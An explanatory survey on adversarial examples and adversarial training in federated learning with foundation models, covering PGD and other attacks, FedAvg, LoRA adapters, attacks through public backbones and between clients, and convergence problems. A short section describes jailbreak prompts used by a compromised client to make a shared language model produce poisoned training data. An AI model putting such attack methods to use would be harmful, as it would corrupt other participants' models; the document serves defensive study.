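# Adversarial examples in federated foundation models: the cost of full adversarial training and the lighter alternatives

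## Adversarial examples, federated learning and foundation models

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, such as hospitals, banks or phone users. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to their own tasks. Using both, a group of hospitals can adapt a public image model to their scans without handing over patient records. Like other neural networks, the adapted model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly in a way that can cause wrong outputs. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates these examples at every training step and trains the model on them. This multiplies the computation for the data owners, who may have little computing power to spare.

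### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image classifier and image they tested, they found an altered image that looked almost the same to a person but that the classifier got wrong. Random noise had much less effect. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when they were so noisy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right on adversarial versions with changes about a sixteenth as large. Other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, also misclassified a sizeable share of the altered images.

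Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced adversarial examples to the way small changes to many inputs add up. If one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker can shift the sum by εmn by moving every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 inputs. Their best-known illustration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, is a photograph that a classifier labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an imperceptible change of at most 0.007 to each pixel value, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

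Finding such a change is an optimisation problem. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. For classifiers L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

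The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the size of δ is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures: L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Most work on images uses L∞. With this measure, a budget of 1/255 is the smallest change that common image files can record, because they store each pixel value in 8 bits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not change its answer over differences smaller than that.

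The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. Take one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Their training settings were a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps:

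1. Add a random change of at most 8 to every pixel value.
2. Run the image through the model, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Add 2 to each value whose gradient is positive and subtract 2 from each value whose gradient is negative.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than 8 from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255. This is the projection.
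5. Go back to the second step, until the model has run seven times.

A pixel value that was 120 in the original may end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and there it stays. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

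PGD-10 is the same procedure with ten steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

Two other attacks are common in robustness tables. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict the class the attacker wants. It minimises the size of δ plus a weighted penalty that disappears only when that class has the highest logit, the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In tables, "CW" often means a PGD attack that uses this penalty as its loss rather than the full attack, and Mądry and colleagues use the label that way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune: two versions of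 PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs.

Robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model still gets right, is always an upper bound, because a better attack might find more errors. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 of them. One cause is that when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust. In one case, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to expose the problem. A result under PGD-10 alone is therefore less trustworthy than one under AutoAttack.

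### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack described earlier, and the procedure that solves it is the inner loop. The minimum outside the brackets is the outer loop, which is ordinary training except that it averages the loss over attacked inputs. For each batch of images, the trainer holds the parameters fixed, runs PGD on every image, and then updates the parameters once using the attacked images and their correct labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the update has changed the model. The procedure is called full adversarial training when it updates every parameter.

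Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, helps justify using the gradient at the attacked image, even though that gradient ignores how the attacker would respond to the new parameters. It shows that if the image is the true worst case, a small step against the gradient lowers the min-max objective. Training real networks violates the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still observed the adversarial loss falling steadily.

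The inner loop made adversarial training slow from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM was fast enough to make the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger perturbation budgets, a network trained on one-step examples learns to handle only those examples and shows no robustness to PGD. The inner loop therefore uses several steps of PGD, each of which requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

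On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They called this result "still far from satisfactory".

### One round of federated averaging

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines federated learning as several clients training a model together, coordinated by a central server, while each client's raw data stays where it is. The paper distinguishes cross-device learning, which involves up to ten billion phones or similar devices with only a fraction available at any moment, from cross-silo learning, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations that are nearly always reachable.

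The basic algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. At the start of a round the server picks a random set S of clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes, and sends the changed parameters back. The server then averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

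$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\, \theta_k ,$$

where θ<sub>k</sub> stands for the parameters from client k, n<sub>k</sub> for the number of its training examples, and n<sub>S</sub> for the number held by all clients in S. If one client has 300 examples and another 100, their parameters count for three quarters and one quarter. The next round starts from the average.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks is risky unless the networks share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters. Averaging two classifiers that had started from the same parameters gave a better model than either of them. FedAvg gives all participating clients the same parameters at the start of each round.

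Clients' data sets usually differ in content as well as size. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's set looks like a random draw from the whole. Otherwise they are non-IID, for example when one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly the elderly. To create an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted a collection of handwritten digits by label and divided it so that most of 100 clients held only two of the ten digits. Training on each client's data then shifts the model towards that client's digits. With the same settings, FedAvg took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on IID data and 229 on this split.

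Federated training does not by itself protect a model against adversarial examples. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier with plain FedAvg on handwritten characters from 3,500 users. It classified 82.61% of unaltered characters correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The perturbation budget was large, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these images are nearly black and white, so a person can still read them after changes of that size.

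### Foundation models and the small parts that clients train

The classifiers in those early experiments were small enough to train from scratch, but foundation models are so large that their users start from parameters somebody else has trained. According to *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the main reason for bringing them into federated learning is that the data for specialised uses in medicine, law or finance are private and scattered, whereas public text and images suffice for general abilities. The models' size makes this difficult. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2024) puts its memory footprint at about 350 GB.

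Two kinds of foundation model matter most for adversarial robustness in this setting. One is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs have similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP embeds the image and the texts, then picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. To use different classes, the user only has to write new texts. The similarities serve as logits, so PGD can be applied unchanged. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels until the image embedding is closer to the text embedding of a wrong class than to that of the correct one.

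Instruction-tuned language models, the other kind of foundation model considered here, are first pre-trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then continues the training on requests paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a request when it might otherwise just continue the text. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Attackers instead swap or append whole tokens, often to get an answer to a harmful request that the developer trained the model to refuse. However, the model converts each token into a vector before processing it, and in this continuous embedding space a budget ε can again limit the size of a change.

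To adapt either kind, clients can leave the pre-trained part, the backbone, frozen and train something much smaller. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this inside the model. Where a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, LoRA keeps W fixed and uses

$$W + BA$$

in its place, with two thin trainable matrices B and A. If W measures 4096 × 4096, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B measures 4096 × 8 and A 8 × 4096, which makes 32,768 entries each and 65,536 together, or 1/256 of the original. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves at first exactly as it did before. After training one can add BA to W once and for all, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the old one.

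Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few extra vectors at its input. With CLIP, for example, trainable vectors can replace the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name. Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each add up to 8,192 parameters. Other versions add the vectors on the image side, among the patches that the image encoder divides a picture into. According to Li and colleagues, prompt tuning can match the performance of full fine-tuning with about a thousandth of the storage and communication.

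Under FedAvg, clients that use LoRA or prompt tuning exchange only the LoRA weights or learned prompts with the server, which averages them as it would a whole model. This reduces the number of parameters each client trains and sends, but computing the loss and its gradient still requires a forward and backward pass through the entire frozen backbone, and PGD repeats this at every step.

### Attacks at inference and attacks during training

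An adversarial example is an input altered to attack a trained model at inference, without changing the model's parameters. Attackers can also target a federated system during training, because the server depends on updates that it cannot check against the data. A malicious client, also called a Byzantine client, sends false updates to ruin the shared model or make it behave as the attacker wants.

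False updates and adversarial examples need different defences. The server can counter false updates by changing its averaging rule, for instance by dropping parameter values far from the median. This does not protect against adversarial examples, which can fool a model even when every client is honest, as in the 0.0% result of Zizzo and colleagues. Adversarial training makes the model harder to fool but assumes that the clients carry it out as agreed.

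The same team showed what can happen when that assumption fails. They adversarially trained a digit classifier with 51 clients, 24 of them malicious. The server used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The malicious clients submitted updates that made the model extremely confident, which flattened the gradient and so defeated PGD. The resulting model scored 81.99% under ordinary PGD but only 0.29% once the attack rescaled the logits.

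Attackers at inference also differ in what they know. PGD in the form above is a white-box attack because it needs gradients, which require a copy of the deployed model with all its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the model, for example a public backbone but not the adapter or prompt that the clients trained.

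## How size, shared weights and adapters affect exposure to attack

Foundation models usually take larger inputs and have far more parameters than the classifiers used in early federated learning, and clients attach adapters or prompts to them. In *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence*, Qiao, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that these features create a "substantially larger attack surface" than traditional federated models have, meaning more points where an attacker can interfere with the system. They give no measurements to support this claim and cite only one article for it, by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), on the challenges of federated large language models.

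The claim groups together features that affect an attacker in quite different ways. It also omits that federated learning itself exposes the model, because every participant receives a copy of the weights.

### Larger inputs

For a small change δ, the loss is nearly a linear function of the input. With d for the number of input values and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to them,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\, \delta_i .$$

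If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one the full distance, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Each term of the sum then equals ε|g<sub>i</sub>|, and the loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i| = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_1 .$$

If the gradient has a fixed Euclidean length G and all its d entries are equally large, each entry has size G/√d, and the attacker can raise the loss by εG√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a 32 × 32 image. With the same ε and G, the attacker can therefore raise the loss 7 times as much on the larger image.

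The factor of 7 is an upper bound, because the rise is at most εG√k if only k of the d entries are nonzero. The growth also depends on the limit applying to each pixel separately. Changing d values by ε each produces a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so the attacker can make a larger total change to a larger image. If the Euclidean distance is limited to ε instead, the rise is εG for any image size.

The assumption that G stays fixed as images grow comes from how networks are initialised. Engineers give a unit with more inputs smaller initial weights, of typical size 1/√n for n inputs, to keep its output in a reasonable range. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted a shift of εmn for a unit whose weights have average size m, which grows in proportion to n if m does not change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*,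 took the smaller weights into account and got growth with √d. They proved it for randomly initialised networks with fully connected and convolutional layers and the common ReLU activation, largely regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. CLIP's encoders and today's large language models all use them, so for foundation models the √d law is a plausible extrapolation.

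Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After training, ‖g‖<sub>1</sub> still grew in proportion to √d, and PGD fooled the networks more often on the larger versions. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size.

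Their attack used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of 1/255, and a linear approximation works best for changes that small. With large budgets, image size can hardly matter for an undefended model, since the federated classifier of Zizzo and colleagues already misclassified every attacked character in very small images.

In these experiments, adversarial training with increasingly strong attacks also flattened the growth with √d and eventually eliminated it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the same point. The trained networks behaved as if they had first shrunk the enlarged images back to 32 × 32.

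Real photographs, unlike enlarged thumbnails, contain more detail at higher resolution, and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and in reduced versions. Vulnerability depended on size much as before. After adversarial training, however, the networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so clients would not necessarily benefit from shrinking their images.

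An attacker may be able to change a picture in fewer dimensions than the picture has. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps images at 224 × 224 but confines the attacker to a lower-dimensional subspace. The attacker's control can also be limited when a client enlarges small pictures to fit a backbone built for large ones. An attacker who alters a 32 × 32 colour picture before it is enlarged to 224 × 224 controls 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 afterwards. Large inputs are not unique to foundation models, since an ordinary classifier of 224 × 224 photographs has the same input dimension d.

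The corresponding argument for text is based on the number of possible sequences. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V<sup>n</sup> sequences of length n, so there are about 10<sup>90</sup> sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. This number is a poor measure of exposure. A 224 × 224 image has about 10<sup>71,820</sup> versions if every value can stay the same or change by 1/255 in either direction, and random ones rarely do any harm. Images are easy to attack because the attacker can use the gradient to find the harmful versions. The gradient is a much rougher guide for discrete tokens, so the attacker has to run the model to test many candidate swaps.

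### More parameters

The bound ε‖g‖<sub>1</sub> does not directly include the number of parameters. An attacker at inference changes the input, not the weights, so adding weights increases exposure only if it makes the loss more sensitive to the input. Under the theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, it does not do so at initialisation, because the size of the gradient then depends on the number of inputs and not on the width or depth of the network.

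A theorem about random weights may not hold after training. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares models of different sizes from several families on classification tasks, under several attacks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more or less robust, although the attack-surface claim suggests they would be less robust. Using more computation for the attack steadily raised its success rate against both undefended and adversarially trained models.

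In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to generate and train on. Federated clients tend to have little data, which favours a larger model, but their computing power also tends to be limited, which favours a smaller one.

In the same work's spam-detection experiments with Pythia language models, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double their previous computation to keep up. This held at every model size tested. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, so very large adversarially trained models might eventually have the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

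Later work also doesn't support the idea that more parameters by themselves make a model easier to fool. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), larger language models took more computation to break, but attacks eventually succeeded about as often as on smaller ones. Part of the extra computation comes from running a larger model at each step of the attack. In *Lorica* (2025), Qi, Xue and colleagues found that larger vision transformers had higher robust accuracy after adversarial training.

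### A public backbone

Model size helps an attacker indirectly, because it leads clients to start from a public model that the attacker can also download.

When clients add adapters to a model, its exposure to attack at inference depends on how much the attacker learns from the backbone, which the clients did not train. In the threat model of Qi and colleagues, the grey-box attacker gets the backbone from a public platform such as Hugging Face. The adapters do not give the attacker a new input to manipulate, and a LoRA adapter merged into the weights does not even change the model's structure.

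The linear approximation shows what such an attacker can achieve. Let s be the gradient that the attacker computes on the public model, and g the gradient of the client's adapted model, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker moves every input value by ε according to the sign of s<sub>i</sub>, and the loss of the client's model changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\, \mathrm{sgn}(s_i) = \varepsilon\,(2a-1)\,\|g\|_1 ,$$

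where a is the share of ‖g‖<sub>1</sub> that lies in entries where s and g have the same sign. If the signs always agree, a is 1 and the attack is as strong as a white-box one. If a is 0.75, the attacker gets half the rise in loss, and if a is 0.5, nothing. LoRA and prompt tuning leave the backbone weights as they were, so one would expect the signs to agree more often than not. How much more often depends on the task and the training, and only a measurement can tell.

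The attacker also needs a loss to maximize, and an image backbone alone has no classes from which to compute a classification loss. CLIP's text encoder is public too, so the attacker can guess the client's classes, write a text prompt for each, and run PGD on the resulting classifier. With other backbones, the attacker can push the altered image's embedding as far as possible from the original's, assuming that whatever the client has added on top of the backbone relies on the embedding.

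Qi and colleagues tested an attack of this type called PAP, which uses the pre-trained model to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image without knowing the client's task. They simulated 15 clients that adversarially trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and averaged the results over the clients. With their own method, Lorica, the models classified 60.83% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack, 57.52% under white-box PGD and 53.18% under PAP. On photographs of traffic signs, the three scores were 81.54%, 73.92% and 74.80%. An attacker with only the public backbone thus did about as much damage as one with the complete model.

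These numbers call for caution. A white-box attacker can do everything a grey-box attacker can, so PAP should not beat PGD unless the two had different budgets or PGD fell short of the worst case. One baseline, federated averaging with PGD training, scored 39.25% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 42.50% under PGD. This is strange because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack should not raise accuracy. Because every model in the comparison was adversarially trained, the results also do not show how much accuracy an ordinary adapted model would lose to an attack through its backbone.

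### Attacks from one client on another

With FedAvg, all clients usually deploy the same model at the end of training, so each participant has the full model and not just the backbone. Unless trusted hardware hides the gradients, any client can run PGD on its own copy and send the resulting adversarial examples to the others. The other clients and the server cannot detect this during training, because the attacker follows the protocol and computes the attack afterwards on its own device. *Assessing Robustness, Privacy, and Fairness in Federated Learning Integrated with Foundation Models* (Li and Wang, 2024) points out that an outsider can get the same access by taking over one client.

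*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates an internal evasion attack with a spam filter that many users train together. A spammer who joins the training can rework a message until it passes their own copy of the filter, and it will then pass everyone else's.

The researchers measured the danger with 40 clients that held non-IID data. The clients trained with FedAvg, alone on their own data, or with FedEM, a personalised method in which clients learn together but end up with different models. For the internal attack, every client computed adversarial examples on its own model and tested them on all the others. For the external attack, the researchers computed the examples on a separate model trained with FedAvg and a different random seed. Both attacks were PGD-10 with a Euclidean budget of 4.5. This budget is large for CIFAR-10,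 because spread evenly over the image it allows each value to change by about 21/255 if values run from 0 to 1. The other data sets were CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, and a collection of real and fake news articles represented as numerical vectors.

| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
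| CIFAR-10 | Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | Each client alone | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CelebA | FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| Fake news | FedAvg | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake news | Each client alone | 79% | 23% | 48% |
| Fake news | FedEM | 76% | 26% | 48% |

With FedAvg, the internal attack succeeded every time. Its success rate was two percentage points higher than the outsider's on CIFAR-10, 13 points higher on CelebA and 25 points higher on the news articles. These gaps probably understate the value of inside access, because the outsider's substitute was a second FedAvg model, and few real outsiders could build one so close to the target. The figures are averages, and results varied widely between clients, with standard deviations of up to 34 points on the news articles.

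Clients that trained alone were much harder to attack, but on CIFAR-10 their models were nearly useless. FedEM was harder to attack than FedAvg but easier than training alone, and on CelebA it was slightly more accurate than FedAvg even on unaltered images. Kim and colleagues also compared the input gradients of different clients' models on CIFAR-10. The gradients were identical under FedAvg, differed somewhat under FedEM and differed most between clients that had trained alone. Attacks succeeded most often under FedAvg and least often between clients that had trained alone, which is consistent with transfer depending on how closely the two models' gradients agree.

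Adversarial training with FedAvg gave only limited protection against internal attackers, who still hold the exact model. When Kim and colleagues combined it with personalised learning, robustness to internal attacks was 60% higher in relative terms.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied how the transfer of adversarial examples between clients depends on the clients' data in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. The clients train with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises a client for moving far from the global parameters during local training. The attacker, a current or former client, computes adversarial examples on its own local model and uses them against another client, whose local model is somewhat different.

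They measure transfer by comparing the loss of the attacker's model with the loss of the victim's model on the same adversarial example x′. A small gap means strong transfer, because an example that raises one loss then raises the other too. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance in parameter space, the gap is at most K times the distance between the two models. Both models start the round from the same global parameters, and each local step can push them further apart if the clients hold different proportions of the classes. Over m local steps the derivation gives

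$$\left| L(\theta_A, x', y) - L(\theta_V, x', y) \right| \;\le\; K\,\|\theta_A - \theta_V\| \;\le\; K\,\eta\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l .$$

Here θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>V</sub> are the parameters of attacker and victim, η is the learning rate, G<sub>l</sub> is the largest gradient l steps before the last one, and b is the factor by which each step can stretch an existing distance. D stands for the difference in data, which the experiments measure by adding up the differences in class proportions. If half of one client's pictures show cats and half show dogs, and another client has 90% cats and 10% dogs, D is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. (The printed theorem has a plus sign in front of the sum, but the proof arrives at a product.)

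According to this bound, clients with the same class proportions are exposed to each other's attacks. It does not prove that clients with different data are safe, because a large D allows a large gap but does not guarantee one.

The experiments trained two convolutional classifiers, VGG11 and WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with 10 or 100 clients and 400 rounds of training. For the non-IID settings, the researchers drew each client's mix of classes at random, with three degrees of unevenness. The attacks used a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They succeeded much less often when the two models were further apart. The loss gap also tended to grow with D, the difference between the clients' data, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one data set and above 0.5 on the other. A larger gap means weaker transfer, so attacks tended to transfer less well between clients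 with more dissimilar data, although Xiong and colleagues describe the relation between transferability and data difference as positive.

Differences between clients' models did not protect them in this experiment. Without adversarial training, VGG11 correctly classified 94.49% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images with IID data and 87.01% with non-IID data, but each of four attacks reduced both figures to below 1%. The same happened with the other network and on SVHN. In Kim and colleagues' FedEM experiment, clients' models kept 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite a larger attack budget, possibly because FedEM lets models differ more, whereas the FedProx penalty keeps them similar.

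Xiong and colleagues also tested a defence that adds an input filter to adversarial training. The filter uses singular value decomposition to split a picture into patterns of different strength, and a trainable mask then weakens the patterns that attacks exploit. Against an iterative attack much like PGD, adversarial training alone gave VGG11 a robust accuracy of 84.22% on CIFAR-10 with IID data, and the filter raised it to 85.39%. The gain was larger for the WideResNet with non-IID data, from 47.38% to 56.45%.

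The 84.22% was measured on examples made with a different client's model. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% with the same budget, but their attacker worked directly on the target model, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A participant who attacks the shared global model does not need examples to transfer from another model.

Neither team used a foundation model. When clients share a frozen backbone, their models can differ only in small parts such as adapters, prompts or classifiers. If the clients average those parts too, each client has white-box access to the final model. If they keep some of them private, an attacking client still has nearly all of the victim's weights. This is a reason to expect attacks to transfer better than between separately trained networks, but a small adapter can change a model's gradients out of proportion to its size, so this needs testing.

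### Malicious prompts

An attacker may not need gradients to manipulate a language model. Li and Wang describe "accessible universal evasion", in which someone manipulates the model through an ordinary written prompt. They call it accessible because it requires no knowledge of optimisation, and universal because such attacks can work across domains, from images to text. Attackers can also reuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that have bypassed other language models' safeguards, whereas a PGD attack usually computes a new change for every image.

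In their main scenario, the server in a federated system uses a language model to produce synthetic training data. Clients describe the data they need, and the server passes these descriptions to the model as prompts. A compromised client could write a description that makes the model produce biased or false examples, which the server then distributes to all clients. The prompt evades the language model's safeguards at inference, but the damage reaches the other clients through training, so the attack's effect is closer to that of data poisoning than to that of an adversarial example. Adversarial training on slightly altered inputs would not stop it, because the other clients would unknowingly be training on bad data.

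Li and Wang's position paper bases the scenario on earlier jailbreaks of individual language models. Its argument also depends on clients asking the shared language model for training data. If they only fine-tune the model, a malicious prompt affects the answer to that prompt and does not spread to the other clients.

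## How adversarial training works across clients

Adversarial training starts from training images, which only the clients have, so the server cannot do it for them. Each client has to attack its own data and train on the result. Zizzo and colleagues set out this procedure in 2020 under the name federated adversarial training. A round runs as in FedAvg, except that each client handles every batch of its local training like this:

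1. It takes N of its own images, runs PGD on K of them against its current copy of the model, and leaves the other N − K unaltered.
2. It adds up the gradients from both groups and updates its copy:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \;+ \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

The client sends only its new parameters to the server, which averages them as usual. Every participating client trains adversarially, so the ratio K/N is a share of each client's batch, not a share of the clients.

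In an idealised test, 51 clients held equal shares of a data set and all took part in every round, with adversarial examples making up half of each batch. On CIFAR-10, the shared model reached 35.59% robust accuracy and 70.29% clean accuracy, compared with 38.58% and 75.20% for adversarial training on pooled data. The largest gap was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where robust accuracy was 69.41% instead of 80.35%. For Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten digits, the clients sent an update after every batch, which left local models little time to drift apart and made these tests easier than most federated training.

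### Trouble with convergence

When Zizzo and colleagues then tried the procedure on handwritten characters from 3,500 users, training was unstable and never converged with K/N at 0.5 or 1. Plain FedAvg had ended with a robust accuracy of 0.0% on the same data, which are non-IID and have 62 classes. Only three clients took part in each round, and each trained once on all its data before sending its update.

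Starting with a lower K/N solved this. The clients used 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and 0.8 for the remaining 2,300, and reached 33.69% robust accuracy and 72.28% clean accuracy. The result depended heavily on the schedule. Switching to 0.5 instead of 0.8 gave only 27.68% robust accuracy, and waiting until round 400 to switch slowed convergence considerably. Such tuning is hard in a real federated system, where nobody can inspect the pooled data.

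Federation was only part of the problem, because adversarial training on the pooled characters also failed to converge without a gentle start. With one, it reached 37.21% robust accuracy and 82.11% clean accuracy. The federated model scored about 4 points lower on attacked characters and 10 points lower on unaltered ones, although the two models were trained with different optimisers. All these robust accuracies are too high, since they fell by another 10 to 20% when Zizzo and colleagues attacked with 100 steps and 40 random starts.

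### Boundaries that no client can defend

Non-IID data makes training harder partly because it can leave many pairs of classes with no client that has images of both. Suppose ten clients train a classifier for 100 classes, and each holds ten classes that no other client has. The classifier has to distinguish 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of classes. Each client has images of both classes for only 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 of these pairs, so the ten clients together cover 450. For the other 4,500 pairs, or 91%, no client has images of both classes. With IID data and enough images, every client would cover all 4,950 pairs.

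A client's attacks also narrow to its own classes as it trains. Write z<sub>j</sub> for the logit of class j and p<sub>j</sub> for its probability. The gradient that PGD follows is then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left( \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \right),$$

so the attack moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to the probability that the model gives that class. Take a client that has leopards and bears but no tigers. Suppose the shared model gives one of its leopard pictures a probability of 0.60 for leopard, 0.30 for tiger and 0.05 for bear. At first the attack mostly pushes the picture towards tiger, which has six times the weight of bear. But no picture on this client is ever labelled "tiger", so training keeps lowering the tiger score. After a while the probabilities might be 0.90 for leopard, 0.002 for tiger and 0.08 for bear. Bear now has 40 times the weight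 of tiger, and the client spends its effort on making leopards hard to confuse with bears.

Suppose one client's data includes leopards but no tigers, and another's includes tigers but no leopards. Neither client trains its model to resist attacks across the boundary between the two classes, so an attacker can exploit that boundary after the server averages the models.

Ordinary federated training has the same gap, but it matters less there. A typical unaltered leopard picture lies some distance from the boundary with tigers, so the model can classify it correctly even if the boundary is slightly misplaced. Robust accuracy requires the boundary to stay more than ε away from the pictures on both sides.

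Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, describe a feedback effect. Each client computes its attacks on its own copy of the model, which local training has already biased towards the client's data. The attacked images inherit this bias, and training on them adds to it. They measured this effect as client drift, the Euclidean distance between a client's parameters and the average. On CIFAR-10, drift increased with the strength of the attack used in training. Robust accuracy also dropped late in federated training, much more than with pooled data.

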